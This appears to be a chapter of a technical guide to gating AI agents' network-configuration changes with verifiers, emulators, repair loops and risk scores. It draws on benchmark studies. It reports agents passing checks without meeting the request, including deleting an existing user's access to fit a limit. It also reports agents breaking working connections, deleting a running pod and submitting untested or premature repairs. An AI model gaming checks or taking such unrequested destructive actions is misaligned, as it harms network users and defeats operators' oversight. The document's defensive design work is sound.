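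A model of correct behaviour also omits the manufacturers' bugs. Krentsel and colleagues describe an incident at Google in which one manufacturer's router sent an unusual but valid BGP announcement, and another manufacturer's routing software crashed while reading it, causing a partial outage.

### Bugs in the verifier

*Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) searches systematically for errors in verifiers. It generates valid configurations, runs each through both a verifier and real router software, and reports any difference. It found several new bugs in the network model of every tool tested, and the tools' developers confirmed most of them. A bug affects an operator only if it concerns commands that the operator's network uses, so the number of bugs doesn't show how often a verdict would be wrong. A team that finds a difference between the verifier and the router software can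 keep the configuration as a permanent test and run it before each verifier upgrade.

A faulty check can let an outage happen, as it did at Facebook on 4 October 2021. According to the company's account, *More details about the October 4 outage*, a command issued during routine maintenance took down the connections between its data centres. Facebook had an audit tool that was supposed to stop such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. Nothing in the case shows that the tool computed forwarding behaviour as Batfish or Hoyan does, so it is evidence only about automatic checks in general. Even so, designers of a verification wall must expect its gates to fail in the same way.

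Errors in a verifier can also distort research on agents. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let agents consult Batfish while repairing faulty configurations, then use Batfish to score the repairs. If Batfish misinterprets a command, a repair could get full marks but fail on a real router.

### Alibaba's daily comparison

Hoyan's developers look for errors by comparing the model with the live network. Every day, Hoyan simulates the network from its current configurations and compares the resulting routes and link loads with the monitoring data. The monitoring system mostly receives only the best route from each router, so Hoyan also queries the routers directly. It asks only about selected important address ranges because listing every route would put too much load on the routers.

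On one link, the real traffic was much heavier than the simulated traffic. The engineers picked a large flow on that link and compared the simulated and real forwarding on each router along its path. In the simulation, one router split the flow between two equally good routes, but the real router used only one. The cause was segment routing, in which the first router writes a packet's path into the packet. The software from this router's manufacturer sets a route's internal cost to zero when segment routing provides the path, so the router used only that route. The other manufacturers confirmed that their routers don't do this.

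Yuan and colleagues classified the inaccuracies they found between September 2022 and March 2023:

| Source of the inaccuracy | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Monitoring data (missing routes, wrong topology, wrong traffic volumes) | 53.9% |
| Preparation of the input, including parsing | 19.2% |
| Simulation (programming errors, manufacturers' behaviour, unsupported features, unpredictable route selection) | 19.2% |
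| Unknown | 7.7% |

More than half of the issues came from bad data, which would make even a perfect simulator give wrong results. Differences between manufacturers account for only 5.8%, but that share should be larger for a new wall, because this project had started in 2017 and its developers had already fixed many of them. The table counts every issue equally, regardless of how much harm it could cause.

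By Alibaba's figures, misconfiguration once caused 56% of the incidents on this network and now causes 5%. Hoyan may not account for the whole drop, because a share can also fall when other kinds of incidents rise, and the company changed much else over those years. Hoyan is still good evidence that operators can keep a model accurate enough for daily use on a network of more than 2,000 routers. This takes continuous work, and experts still have to trace many of the differences between the model and the devices by hand.

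A small network can do the same with less effort. On the company network, the wall could read the forwarding tables of all five devices each night and compare them with the verifier's. If the tables differ, the wall should deny changes that depend on the affected device or feature until somebody explains the difference. A match is weaker evidence, because it covers only the commands already in use, and the agent's next diff may contain a command that isn't.

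### Run the manufacturers' own software

New commands can be tested in an emulated copy of the network, which runs the manufacturers' router software on ordinary servers. CrystalNet, which Microsoft researchers published in 2017, does this for large production networks. Because it runs the actual software, it reproduces differences between manufacturers and many software bugs without anyone having to describe them.

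Krentsel and colleagues combine emulation with analysis of all packets and call the result model-free verification. Their prototype works as follows:

1. An open-source emulator starts a container with the manufacturer's software for each router and connects the containers like the real links.
2. The routers load the configurations, receive recorded BGP announcements and exchange routes until their forwarding tables stop changing.
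3. A program reads the forwarding tables through a standard interface.
4. Batfish's packet analysis takes these tables in place of the ones it would have simulated, and compares the paths of all packets before and after the change.

The first test removed a BGP session from a network of six routers, and the prototype correctly reported which connections were lost. This shows that the parts work together, but it is little evidence of how many real faults the method would find.

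The prototype still needs a lot of computing power. An emulated Arista router takes half a processor core and one gigabyte of memory, so a server with 32 cores can run about 60. Krentsel and colleagues ran 1,000 devices on a cluster of 17 machines. For a copy of part of Google's network, with 30 routers from several manufacturers and millions of BGP routes, the first start took 12 to 17 minutes. After that, loading the configurations and waiting for the routes to settle took about three minutes. Ye and colleagues cite a cost of about $100 an hour to run CrystalNet for one data centre. In 2020, they could not get emulation software for every device in Alibaba's network. According to Krentsel and colleagues, all the major manufacturers now offer such software.

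An emulation produces one set of forwarding tables, for one set of working links and outside announcements. The packet analysis then covers every packet, but only for those tables. As with simulation, each link failure needs its own run, so testing every single-link failure in a network of 500 links would take 501 emulations, including one with all links working. At three minutes each, they would take about 25 hours if run one at a time. A solver avoids the repeated runs, but its results are reliable only if its model is correct.

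If the routers could settle on more than one set of routes, repeated emulation runs may reveal the other outcomes but can't show that every outcome has appeared. Emulated routers also have no physical forwarding chips, so an emulation would have missed a hardware fault at Google that once kept a router from installing the expected forwarding entries in its chip.

The wall can therefore run the verifier on every diff and add an emulation when a diff uses an unparsed line, an unsupported feature or an untested combination of command and device. If the two give different results for any packet, the wall should deny the diff and pass the case to an engineer, who may find a bug in either. Matching results don't rule out an error in the packet analysis, because both methods share it in this prototype.

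### Test connections on a running cluster

Some systems let a program test a change on a real installation. Kubernetes runs software in small units called pods across a cluster of machines, and its network policies determine which pods may communicate. In *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent LLM Pipeline for Verified Kubernetes Network Policy*, Mahmood and Song present NetPolAgent, which has language models write these policies and then tests them on a live test cluster.

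One language-model agent writes the policy and another reviews it. An ordinary program then submits it to Kubernetes for trial validation. If Kubernetes accepts the format, the program applies the policy, starts client and server pods, and tries to connect them. Another agent corrects policies that fail, for up to five rounds. The live check takes about eight seconds per round.

The test set had 1,410 policies. Without the correcting agent, two small models with three billion parameters each had pass rates of 77.8% and 73.8%. With it, the rates rose to 97.2% and 96.6%. Two much larger models reached 100% with or without it. Without correction, the small models wrote 93 and 97 policies that had valid syntax but controlled traffic wrongly. Kubernetes accepted these without a warning, and the connection tests caught them.

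However, the program takes the expected result of each test from the policy, not from the original request. Suppose a request asks for access to 100.0.32.0/24 and the model writes 100.0.23.0/24. The test server's address lies outside both ranges, so the program expects the connection to be blocked, finds that it is blocked, and passes the policy. Only the reviewing language model might notice the wrong range. The experiments covered just three kinds of policy on a single-machine cluster with one type of network software. The reported figures also don't fit together well. Of the first small model's successful policies, 92.2% reportedly needed no correction, yet only 77.8% of all its policies passed when correction was off.

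Connection tests for the payment servers should be based on the approved request and include addresses that must stay blocked. These tests would check that D's software applies an access list as expected, but they would cover only a sample of the possible connections.

### Let language models write the network model

Much of the trouble with network models comes from writing and updating them, so researchers have begun to give that work to language models. TypoNet, the prototype by Hè described earlier, uses language models to write and update logical rules. When its refuting component finds evidence against a rule, such as a measurement showing that one device can reach another, the component that wrote the rule has to repair it.

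TypoNet raised 214 such counterexamples while building its rules. When Hè switched off the refuting component, agreement with the behaviour held back for testing fell from 97.4% to 41%. The language model still wrote plausible rules, but some never applied to any real state of the network. Hè also planted 50 wrong rules, made by altering correct ones, and the refuting component caught 48. These are preliminary results from emulated networks. A language model's own mistakes may be subtler than the planted ones, and the general rules leave out the manufacturer-specific behaviour that caused Hoyan so much trouble.

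Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, go further and let a coding agent change the verifier's program. A trusted reference, such as a set of emulated routers, supplies the correct routes for a given configuration and situation. The system then puts two questions to the solver. With e for the situation, r for each route from the reference and r# for the corresponding route in the model, they are:

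- Does e ∧ (r₁ = r₁# ∧ r₂ = r₂# ∧ …) have a solution? It should, because otherwise the model excludes what the routers really do.
- Does e ∧ (r₁ ≠ r₁# ∨ r₂ ≠ r₂# ∨ …) have a solution? It should not, because otherwise the model permits routes that the routers would never choose.

A model that excludes real routes is more dangerous for a wall than one that includes extra routes. The solver can prove an invariant without considering the excluded routes, so the wall can accept an unsafe change. Extra routes produce counterexamples that can't occur, which can make the wall refuse safe changes.

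If either answer is wrong, the coding agent receives the case, edits the model and reruns all the tests. A second agent reads the edited program and invents harder tests. The process ends when all tests pass and the second agent can't find any more. The method assumes that each network settles on only one set of routes.

Protogeros and colleagues used this process to add three features to a verifier of about 3,000 lines: OSPF areas, which divide a large network into regions; BGP route reflection, in which some routers relay routes for others; and a kind of private network that shares the operator's routers. They ran each task once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with Claude Sonnet 5. All six runs ended with a verifier that passed every test in a final set of 544 to 648 tests, at a cost of $19 to $42. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed all three tasks.

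In the route reflection task, the agents first followed the published standard for choosing between routes. The reference compared two of the criteria in the opposite order, and the tests led the agents to copy it. But the reference for this task and for OSPF areas was Batfish, so the new verifier could have inherited any errors in Batfish. Only the private network task used emulated routers as the reference.

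A verifier could also pass the tests and still be too slow to use. On a network of 18 routers, the OSPF model written by Opus could not finish a check on single link failures within 20 minutes, while the one written by Sonnet took 0.16 seconds. With Opus's first version, a wall that denies changes when a check times out would have blocked every change. When told in general terms to make the model scale, Opus cut the time to 0.4 seconds.

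### A language model in the trusted part

Protogeros and colleagues defend letting a language model write the verifier, even though the wall exists because language models make mistakes. They argue that device models written by people also lack proofs and rely on tests. Once written, the verifier is an ordinary program that gives the same answer each time, and text in a ticket or log can't change its verdict. Hè likewise doesn't require users to trust the language model's output, since a rule counts only after the evidence has failed to refute it.

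These replies correctly describe how the verifier runs, but they rely heavily on the tests. The evidence can refute a wrong rule only in the situations it covers. In the experiments by Protogeros and colleagues, a language model also wrote the additional tests, and in half of the runs the same model had written the code. They acknowledge that running out of ideas for tests does not mean that no errors remain.

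Mistakes shared by the agent and the verifier are a particular danger in a verification wall. Suppose the agent writes a diff that relies on the published order for choosing routes, and a related language model has built the same order into the verifier. If the routers don't follow that order, the diff can pass and the routers still choose a different path. A person who wrote the verifier from the standard could make this mistake too, but two related models are more likely to share errors than two teams working independently.

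For now, such a verifier is safest as an extra gate that can deny changes but cannot override a denial from the established verifier. An error in the extra gate could then cause false refusals but could not let through a diff that the wall would otherwise have stopped. The network agent must have no way to edit the verifier, its tests or its reference data. Engineers should review each new version and test it against emulated routers, using cases that the coding agent has never seen.

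## Return failed checks to the agent for repair

When a gate denies a diff, the reason for the denial can help the agent write a better one. Many mistakes are small enough to correct this way. In the agent's first proposal for the monitoring ticket, the permit line is right but sits below the deny line, so the wall could return this message:

```
verdict         deny
rule broken     reach 10.1.7.20 -> 10.2.5.0/24, TCP port 443
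packet          TCP, 10.1.7.20 to 10.2.5.9, port 443
path            A - C1 - W - D
dropped by      D, server-facing list, entry 2 (deny everything else)
never reached   D, server-facing list, entry 3 (the new permit line)
```

The repair then takes four steps:

1. The agent edits a working copy of the configurations, which no device uses.
2. It may run a verifier on the working copy, as often as its budget allows.
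3. It submits a new typed diff against the live configurations.
4. The wall takes a fresh snapshot and runs every check again, including those that the earlier diff passed.

The full rerun is necessary because a correction can break something that worked before, and a colleague may have edited D in the meantime. In this example, the agent would move the permit line to the top of the list. That turns diff 1 into diff 4, which the wall allows.

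A single counterexample can also mislead the agent. If the message about diff 2 shows only the packet from 10.1.7.11, the agent might add a deny line for that address, which leaves 65,533 unapproved addresses with access. The verifier would reject that diff too and return a packet from another address, and the loop could continue for thousands of rounds. This is another reason for the wall to report the whole set of offending packets.

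### The verifier as a tool and as a gate

A verifier is a tool if the agent decides when to run it and what to do with the result, and a gate if every diff must pass it before reaching the executor. The same program can serve as both, but only in separate runs.

Asadli and colleagues gave their repair agents a verifier as a tool. The agent calls "verify" to test its working copy, "rollback" to undo every edit since the last successful verification, and "submit" to hand in the result. The prompt includes an instruction to verify before submitting, but the agent can still submit an untested repair. If it runs out of steps, the system submits whatever the working copy contains. Untested submissions do no harm in an experiment that only scores repairs. On a live network, the wall's gate has to run after "submit" and ignore any pass the agent reports, because the agent may have tested an older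 version of the diff.

In *TopoEdge* (2026), a system that generates and repairs network configurations, a single language-model agent runs the tests, shortens the logs and then drafts the corrections. The test software still produces the verdicts, but a language model collects them, so a verification wall could use this arrangement only as a tool.

### What the agent needs to know about a failure

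In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023), Mondal, Tang and colleagues tested the repair loop within months of GPT-4's release. They found that GPT-4 alone wrote promising drafts with serious errors in topology, syntax and meaning, so they added verifiers and a program that turned each finding into a new prompt. They used this system to translate a router's configuration from Cisco's language to Juniper's, and to configure several routers so that outside networks could not send traffic to each other through them. Both tasks ended with verified configurations, though people still had to write some of the prompts. The system sent 10 automatic prompts for every human prompt in the translation task and 6 in the other.

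This ratio, which Mondal and colleagues call leverage, measures how much of the correcting a program can do. It doesn't measure the quality of the drafts, since a model that makes more mistakes that a program can describe will have higher leverage. *Making Network Configuration Human Friendly* (2023) proposed a similar loop for the NetBuddy system, but in the prototype people still checked the output and gave the feedback themselves.

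Mondal and colleagues concluded that feedback must specify where the error is and how to fix it. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested a similar idea in TextWorld, an environment for text-based games. Messages that gave the location of a mistake, the observed value and the permitted alternatives led to much better repairs than the raw error message. Giving the location without the alternatives was not enough. It made little difference whether the details came as prose or in labelled fields.

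A wall can easily list the alternatives when a field has a wrong value or a new line could go in only a few places, but it can't list every acceptable way to reroute traffic. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (Qi, Yu and Huang, 2025) instead matches each type of failure to a type of instruction. If an interface is missing, the agent has to attach it. If two routers fail to connect, it has to define the neighbour with the required settings. If a destination is unreachable, it has to correct the addresses or pass routes from one protocol to another. Such instructions save attempts, but they can be wrong. For example, the agent shouldn't be told to restore most users' access to the payment servers, because that access is blocked on purpose.

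### Repairs in a single attempt

The value of feedback depends on how well models repair networks without it. Protogeros and colleagues tested this on the 231 faulty networks in Cornetto, their April 2026 benchmark.

Real configurations are confidential, so a generator writes synthetic ones. It takes the layout of a real network from a public collection, plans the addresses, routing areas and BGP sessions, and turns the plan into router configurations. Then it adds faults from a library of 27 types, such as a wrong network number for a BGP neighbour, two routers with the same OSPF identifier, or a deny rule at the top of an access list. Each type appears alone, and 50 combinations of two to eight faults cover every feasible pair. The generator applies each of these 77 sets to a small, a medium and a large network.

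The benchmark derives an average of about 12,700 properties from each correct network, covering reachability, isolation, waypointing and the number of paths that share the load. The faults change only 0.44% of the configuration lines on average, but they alter 6.8% of the properties, and almost half in the worst case.

The model receives the topology, the configurations and the list of violated properties, and must return all its edits at once. GPT-5.2 did best of the nine models, with a complete repair and no new damage in 25.5% of the scenarios. Claude 4.5 Opus managed 24.3% and broke fewer healthy properties. A gate that required a complete repair would therefore have rejected about three quarters of the best model's diffs.

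A repair loop suits some of these failures. As the number of faults grew, the models tended to find some of them and stop, and returning a verifier's list of remaining violations would prompt them to continue. In other cases the model diagnosed the faults correctly but still failed to repair them. Models also did better with the whole network's configurations than with only the faulty files, so an agent should be able to read the configurations of devices other than the one named in an error message.

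Cornetto is easier than real repair work in two respects. The model starts with an exact list of what is broken, which few tickets contain, and its repair doesn't have to keep working if links fail. Protogeros and colleagues left out link failures because the models already struggled without them.

### What verifier feedback changed

Asadli and colleagues used Cornetto to test agents that could open files, edit a working copy and call the verifier. They scored each repair with two measures:

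fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

F is the number of violated properties the repair restores, U the number it leaves violated, and R the number of healthy properties it breaks. Suppose a fault violates ten properties, and a repair restores eight of them but breaks ten others. The fix score is 8/20, or 40%, and the regression rate is 10/20, or 50%.

The table gives averages over all 231 scenarios. Each agent had 30 steps. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

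| Model and setting | Fix score | Regression rate | Left violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, single attempt | 33.9% | 13.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent without feedback | 45.2% | 4.4% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with feedback | 40.8% | 1.3% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, with feedback and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent without feedback | 18.6% | 5.6% | 75.8% |
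| Qwen3.5-9B, agent with feedback | 20.0% | 2.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with feedback and all files supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% | 76.9% |

Feedback reduced regressions for both models. GPT-5 mini also repaired less, and Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra verification made it more cautious. The step limit may be part of the reason, since each verification and each opened file uses a step. When GPT-5 mini received all the files at the start, its fix score rose to 49.1% with the same low regression rate, so verification does not have to lower the fix score. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did worse when it received all the files at once.

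Most of GPT-5 mini's improvement in safety came before it had any feedback. Its regression rate fell by 8.9 percentage points when it could open files and edit step by step, and by another 3.1 when it could call the verifier.

The remaining 1.3% shows why a wall needs a gate as well as a tool. The tool reports every regression that the final scoring would count, so calling it once more before submission would have revealed all of them. The agents still submitted some harmful repairs, which a gate checking the same properties would have denied.

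These averages do not show how many diffs would pass such a gate. The gate denies a diff for a single regression, and a rate of 1.3% could come from a few repairs that broke a lot or from many that each broke a little. A low rate can also mean the model did almost nothing. In the single-attempt test, the small model GPT-OSS-20B had a regression rate of only 2.0%, but its fix score was 1.7%.

### Agents on running test networks

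In other experiments, agents configured emulated or virtual networks and could see the effects. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 96 task templates, built from manufacturers' manuals, tutorials and community exercises, with five variants of each. The agents had up to 20 turns to work on several emulated routers running manufacturers' software. They could run diagnostic commands but could not see the tests used to score them.

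In one successful run, an agent repaired a mistake it had made. The agent had to steer traffic for three address ranges across four routers that used RIP, a simple routing protocol. On one router, it added a rule that made the route to the first range look longer. Later it added a similar rule for the third range on the same interface, which silently replaced the first rule. The agent found the problem in the routing tables, restored the first rule and moved the other to a different router. It passed all the hidden tests after 19 turns.

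The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning switched off, passed 85.2% of the 480 tasks. Qwen3-8B passed fewer than 10% with reasoning on or off. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted a task as finished, the hidden tests showed it was wrong about 4% of the time, compared with about half the time for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on.

Some agents replaced their assigned task with a more familiar one. In one run, the agent used its own addressing scheme instead of the addresses specified in the task. The configuration was reasonable in itself and failed only because the hidden tests checked for the specified addresses.

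Liu and colleagues count commands that a router rejects, but they do not measure unsafe actions, so a harmful command that the router accepts is not counted. They also acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes or break connections outside the task, because they test for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them.

Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NETARENA*, do measure safety, and they do so after every action. If s₁ to s_T are the states of the network after each of the agent's T actions, a run counts as safe only if

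s_t satisfies the task's constraints for every t from 1 to T.

An agent that breaks a working connection and later restores it can be correct but not safe. The benchmark generates new tasks on demand for planning data-centre capacity, repairing routing faults, and correcting Kubernetes network policies. Five agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B averaged between 13% and 38%. Unsafe actions included assigning wrong addresses that broke working connections and deleting a running pod. The GPT-4o agents often made unsafe changes to Kubernetes policies, while other agents often failed to act even when a safe repair existed.

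An unsafe intermediate step does no harm on a working copy, which is a strong reason to keep the repair loop away from live devices. The order of the steps still matters when the executor applies the finished diff.

Long loops can also fail in ways that a final score does not show. In *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026), GPT-5 completed 24.0% of its 75 runs and had a "meltdown" in 38.7%. This label covers repeating one command, issuing several destructive commands close together, running diagnostics without acting, making almost no progress over many turns, and submitting far too early. OSPF tasks were especially hard because an early mistake spoils the later steps that depend on it.

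Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the best ones available in September 2026. NetArena's are the oldest, and the study of verifier feedback used a small version of GPT-5. A few experiments used newer models. NetConfArena includes DeepSeek-V4, and *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* used GPT-5.4 mini. *RoutingBench* (2026) tested the full GPT-5.4 on data-centre networks of up to 50,000 routers. At that size, at least a quarter of its tasks exceeded the model's context window or the one-hour limit. Its agents analysed configuration changes but did not repair them.

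Current models would probably repair more networks than these figures suggest. But they might not submit fewer diffs that pass the checks for the wrong reasons, because a model that is better at finding correct repairs may also be better at finding any diff that passes.

### Passing the checks without meeting the request

GraphCue, the system by Qi and colleagues, repeats the loop until its verifier passes a configuration or 20 attempts have failed. GraphCue writes code that configures a network, using the most similar validated network as an example. The verifier builds the target network in containers, runs the code and returns a report. Of 628 test cases, 54.0% passed within five attempts and 88.2% within 20. Without the retrieved example, 71.8% passed within 20. The paper also reports that 36% of successes needed at most five attempts, but the 54.0% and 88.2% pass rates imply 61%, so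 it is uncertain how quickly the loop succeeds.

The loop stops when the verifier passes a configuration, and the evaluation counts that pass as a success. The 88.2% is therefore the share of cases in which the agent eventually passed the checks. An independent test of the same configurations might give a lower figure.

Suppose D has room for only three entries in its access list and a gate enforces this limit. Diff 4 would add a fourth entry, so the wall denies it and returns "list too long". The agent deletes the permit line for 10.1.7.10 to make room and resubmits. The new diff respects the limit and satisfies the three rules for the payment servers, but it cuts off an existing user. The agent responded sensibly to each denial, but none of the messages mentioned 10.1.7.10.

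A simple model shows how repeated attempts increase the risk. Suppose each attempt produces a correct diff that passes with probability p, and a wrong diff that passes with probability q. Otherwise the wall denies the diff and the agent tries again, up to n times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the wall ends up allowing a wrong diff is

q / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ).

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of producing a correct diff that the wall allows and q of producing a wrong diff that it allows, and the agent stops at the first allowed diff. With p = 10% and q = 2%, the probability that the wall allows a wrong diff is 2% after one attempt, 7.9% after five and 15.4% after 20. For a harder request with p = 1% and the same q, it reaches 30.4% after 20 attempts, and two thirds of the diffs that the wall allows are wrong. If no correct diff exists, every diff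 it allows is wrong.

These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because feedback changes what the agent does next. Good feedback raises p, but it can also raise q by revealing which rules the wall enforces and, indirectly, which it does not.

The value of q also depends on the type of check. If a wall tests only three connections that should fail, an agent can pass by blocking exactly those three. That would not work with a verifier that covers all packets, so the remaining risks are missing rules and errors in the network model.

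### Held-back checks, limits and comparisons

One remedy is to leave some rules out of the feedback. On the company network, the wall could hold back the rule that 10.1.7.10 must keep its access. The agent cannot read this rule, and no error message mentions it. If a diff passes all the other checks but breaks the held-back rule, the wall denies it and sends the case to an engineer. It does not return the case to the agent, because even a denial without an explanation reveals some information, and with enough attempts the agent could find a diff that passes by chance. The drawback is that engineers receive some cases that the agent could have repaired with a full explanation.

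Researchers have used hidden checks on test networks, but mainly to score agents, as in NetConfArena and *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* In the second, the hidden evaluator does not affect whether a finished task is accepted. These experiments show that hidden checks are practical, but they did not measure how many harmful diffs a wall would stop by hiding some of its rules from the agent.

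Most of these experiments limited the number of attempts, and Asadli and colleagues varied the limit. With feedback, GPT-5 mini's fix score was 28.5% with a limit of 10 steps, 42.7% with 20 and 40.8% with 30, so raising the limit from 20 to 30 brought no benefit. Qwen3.5-9B's regression rate rose as the limit increased. These results cover repair quality and cost, but don't show whether late successes are more likely to miss the intent.

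The wall should count submissions per ticket itself, because an agent that restarts may lose its own count. A team might allow 20 calls to the verifier as a tool but only three submissions to the gate. The planner–executor procedure described earlier is stricter and hands the case to a person after the first denial. A run could also end early on some of the warning signs that Twabi and colleagues define, such as the same command four times in a row or ten diagnostic steps without a change. In the model above, a limit reduces the number of wrong diffs that the wall allows but not their share among all allowed diffs, so a limit cannot replace better checks.

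The most direct evidence supports comparing the network before and after the change. Cornetto's regression rate makes this comparison, and the agents that received it as feedback broke fewer healthy properties. A wall needs the finer comparison by packet class described earlier. It should also compare every attempt with the live network, because comparing it with the previous attempt would treat damage from the second attempt as normal in the third.

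In the example with the full access list, the comparison would show that 10.1.7.10 has lost its access, and the agent can safely see the whole result. If the agent keeps revising until the comparison shows only the change in the approved request, it has carried out the request, provided that the request is stated correctly and the network model is accurate.

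## Decide whether to apply, refuse or ask a person

By this point the wall has several results for one diff: the policy verdict, the verifier's result for each invariant, the comparison of traffic before and after, and any mismatch between the model and the devices. It has to turn them into one decision, and it should consider them in this order:

```
1  a check failed                 refuse, and return the reason to the agent
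2  a check gave no answer         refuse, and send the case to an engineer
3  the risk is high or unknown    ask a person
4  otherwise                      apply
```

The gate still returns only allow or deny. "Ask a person" means the gate denies the diff until a signed approval of those exact lines arrives. The wall then runs every check again, because the network may have changed during the review.

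The wall should refuse a diff that fails a check, even if its risk score is low. Diff 2 opens the payment servers to every user, but it adds only one line to one device, as diff 4 does, so a score based only on the size of the edit would be the same for both. A reviewer shouldn't be able to override a failed check either. An engineer who thinks the isolation rule is wrong can ask its owner to change it, and the wall then tests the diff against the new version.

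To the gate's conditions on policy and invariants, Bilal and colleagues add a limit on risk:

Risk(Δ) ≤ θ,

where Δ is the diff and θ is the highest risk permitted at the agent's level of authority. Taken literally, this denies a diff above θ without any review. But the survey also recommends reducing an agent's autonomy when tests cover the changed lines poorly, and sending the diff to a person does that.

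*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order for agents in general. Rules that deny actions come first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and a person decides everything else. The wall should use the same default, so a diff goes to a person if the wall can't compute its risk score.

### When a check gives no answer

A verifier may time out, fail to parse a command, or get no reply from a device. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give inconclusive checks their own verdict. Their monitor checks agents that handle email, documents and purchasing. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, when its record of where the data came from is incomplete, "unknown". When the gate blocked both violations and unknowns in their tests, the rate of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell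 from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

The wall usually denies by default because allowing a harmful diff can do much more harm than denying a harmless one. A wrong denial makes the monitoring host wait another day for its access, while a wrong approval may leave the payment servers open all night.

Violations and unknowns still need different responses. After a violation, the agent should write a different diff. After an unknown, the diff may be correct, and asking the agent to change it would only push the agent towards a version that the verifier can process. An engineer can instead give the verifier more time, split the diff into parts that each pass alone, or run the manufacturers' software in an emulation. The mistyped range on router A shows why approving the diff by eye is not a substitute for these checks.

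### The risk score

For diffs that pass every check, Bilal and colleagues propose this score:

Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast is the blast radius, an estimate of how much of the network the change could affect. Novelty is the distance from changes known to be safe. Coverage measures how well the tests exercise the lines and behaviour the diff touches. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

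Diff 4 is the single permit line at the top of D's access list. The payments team has approved it, as the policy requires, but a network engineer may also need to review it. In this example, the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.25. The diff affects one of five devices, so its blast radius is 0.2. Its novelty is 0.1, because engineers have added many similar lines.

```
coverage 0.9    0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15    apply
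coverage 0.2    0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36    ask a person
```

The decision changes at a coverage of about 0.57. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from data. The survey gives no calibrated values for the weights or the threshold.

The score also depends on how a team measures each part. If blast radius means the share of devices that the diff edits, the mistyped range on router A and diff 4 both get 0.2. If it means the share of devices whose forwarding or filtering changes, diff 4 still gets 0.2 but the mistyped range gets 1.0. That adds 0.5 to its score, which is enough to send it to a person regardless of the other two parts. The verifier has already computed these differences, so the better measure takes little extra computation.

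Risk labels carry some information. In *Implementing technology change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. It found that 3.8% of the changes firms had labelled "major" led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. But major changes accounted for only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents. Roughly four in five incidents came from changes without that label, so the wall's other checks have to catch most of the harm.

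The low incident rate also makes calibration hard. At 1.6%, a team that makes 500 changes a year would see about eight incidents, too few to fit three weights and a threshold.

### Which lines the tests exercise

A team may have hundreds of tests but none that check the line an agent has just changed, even indirectly. *Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) presents NetCov, a tool for finding such gaps. NetCov counts a line as covered if a test checks either the line itself or a forwarding entry that the line helps to produce.

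A test can cover configuration lines on a different router from the entry it checks. For example, a test that checks whether router R1 has a route to an address range attached to R2 covers the lines on R1 that set up its BGP session with R2 and accept the route. It also covers the lines on R2 that announce the range. NetCov finds these lines by working backwards from the tested entry through the routes and messages that led to it.

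Xu and colleagues applied NetCov to Internet2, a backbone that connects US universities and research institutions. Three tests from earlier research covered only 26% of its configuration lines. NetCov's report showed, for example, that the tests checked only one of five classes of route that the routers should reject. Three more tests raised coverage to 43%. Another 28% of the lines, such as routing policies that no BGP session used, could never take effect.

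More tests don't always add much coverage. In a synthetic data-centre network, three tests with different purposes each covered 81% or 82% of the lines, but together they covered only 85%, because they mostly exercised the same lines.

Xu and colleagues point out that high coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because a test can exercise a line without checking the right thing. For example, the test packet from 10.1.7.20 exercises the new line in diff 2 but doesn't reveal the hole.

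NetCov could not have supplied the coverage of 0.9 for diff 4. It doesn't analyse access-list lines, and it doesn't model OSPF or IPv6. Xu and colleagues mention another definition that would work here, under which a line is covered if altering it changes a test result. They avoided it because it takes much more computing and the results can be hard to interpret, but it is practical for a single new line. The wall could alter the permit line in diff 4 in four ways and test the three rules for the payment servers each time:

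| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the line | The reach rule fails |
| Move it below the deny line | The reach rule fails |
| Permit all of 10.1.0.0/16 | The isolation rule fails |
| Permit every port from 10.1.7.20 | All three rules hold |

The rules detect three of the four alterations, which gives a coverage of 0.75 and a risk of 0.195. They miss the fourth because of the gap in the rules about ports. Both figures depend on which alterations the team chooses, so they are better for finding gaps than for comparing networks.

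### A risk rating that fell before an outage

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian operator Rogers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the outage to a configuration cleanup in which Rogers staff removed an access-list filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed to the core. The core routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes.

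The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the upgrade "High" risk, but after the earlier phases succeeded, its risk algorithm lowered the sixth phase's rating to "Low". Staff therefore didn't have to give the change extra scrutiny, get higher-level approval or test it in a laboratory.

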